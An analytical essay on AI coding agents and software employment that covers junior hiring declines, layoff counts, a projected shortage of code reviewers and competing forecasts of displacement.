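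Job advertisements for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. That is a good sign for demand, but advertisements can grow quickly from a low level, and the total does not show how many are for beginners. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also cite research in which AI led employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

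### Counting layoffs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across all kinds of jobs. As Lichtenberg explains, the count includes only announced cuts. It leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that go unfilled after people leave. Since AI seems to have affected young workers mainly through hiring, a count of layoffs misses most of what the payroll studies found. Goldman used a model to estimate the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

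The count can also be too high, because companies choose which reason to give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. This roughly 30-fold drop in five months does not reflect a similar drop in what AI can do. Some companies may also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. The firm's Andy Challenger said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

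The layoff count is therefore a poor measure of how much programming AI has automated. Goldman's other observation, that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers in general, is more useful. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August the bank still described AI's effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By December, Goldman analyst Sarah Dong wrote that the effects had become increasingly visible.

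### Why juniors come first

A junior programmer's usual work closely resembles a benchmark task, because a senior colleague picks a small bug, describes it clearly, and checks the fix. METR's time horizons describe the work of someone new to a project, so an agent with a one-week horizon competes much more directly with a new hire than with a maintainer who knows why earlier attempts to change a module failed.

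Raymond and Dillon's results fit this explanation. Firms hired fewer junior software engineers, who write code to a specification. They hired as many junior infrastructure staff as before, whose job of looking after running systems is part of the work between a demo and a finished product. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors likewise found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people delegate whole tasks to AI. Employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where people used AI more as a collaborator.

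*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of more than 30 million GitHub commits, found that the benefits of AI tools appeared to go to experienced developers. They can tell which of an agent's suggestions to keep, and they still do the reviewing.

Experience helps less once people lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found displaced workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest. A senior programmer may be less likely than a junior to lose their job but worse off if they do.

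### Who will review the code in 2040

Today's code reviewers learned to review by writing code, breaking things and having someone more experienced explain what went wrong. If firms stop hiring juniors, they save money now but train fewer of the people who will later have to check the AI agents' work.

Suppose 5% of a firm's 100 reviewers leave each year, and the firm replaces those who leave with people it hired as juniors five years earlier. It then cuts junior hiring by 45%. The number of reviewers stays the same for five years because their replacements are already in training. After that, only 2.75 people a year are ready to replace those who leave. The firm has about 90 reviewers ten years after the cut and 82 after fifteen. If agents keep increasing the amount of code to review, the shortage will be worse than the drop in headcount alone.

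The delay makes the problem easy to ignore. Firms also have a reason to leave the training to others, since a competitor can hire away a programmer as soon as she becomes useful. If every firm reasons this way, there will be too few experienced programmers to hire.

The importance of this shortage depends on how long the last-mile gap lasts. If AI can review code reliably by 2030, human reviewers will no longer be needed by the time the shortage arrives. But firms that stopped training people in 2026 will have made an expensive mistake if the gap lasts until the 2040s. A manager who believes that agents will always need supervision therefore has the most reason to keep hiring juniors.

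Agents are not yet ready to replace the missing reviewers. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could do most of the requests in isolation finished only about half of the chains, largely because they did not notice their own mistakes and built on them. When the researchers asked agents to review code, the agents could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, agents asked a clarifying question in only 3% of their turns, and errors usually surfaced only when users inspected the work.

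Hiring juniors may not be enough to train them. Someone who accepts an agent's code all day gets little practice at debugging. Firms could have juniors do some tasks by hand, or have them find bugs deliberately planted in working code, an exercise AI companies can also use to train models. Either would take up senior colleagues' time, which is already scarce.

### Forecasts of fast and slow displacement

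In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Crane and Soto cite the article as an example of a prediction that AI will soon transform the economy. His five years end in May 2030. By June 2026 employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 11%, and AI may account for only part of that decline.

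The prediction about entry-level programming jobs could come true even if the last-mile gap doesn't close. Juniors would have to be doing mostly work that agents can already do or soon will, and senior staff would need time to review and finish the results. Demand for software would also have to grow too slowly to make up for the juniors' lost work. The prediction about unemployment requires much more, because AI would have to replace people in many other office jobs, where work is often harder to check, and those people would have to fail to find other work.

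Most programmers of every age could lose their jobs by 2030 only if the gap between demos and finished products closed. Within about three years, agents would have to take over review, operations and most decisions about what to build, and employers would have to trust them with that work.

Sceptics rely on different assumptions, some of which are no safer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that AI will change work about as gradually as earlier technologies did. Someone who expects cheap software to create more jobs must assume that customers will want much more of it and that every product will still take some human time.

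SIEPR bases its argument on the record so far, which shows no broad fall in employment in exposed occupations. This describes the present fairly, but it predicts future employment only if future tools affect jobs much as past ones did. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about two hours. The horizon is now about a working week, and firms using the newer models have had only months to decide how many people to hire.
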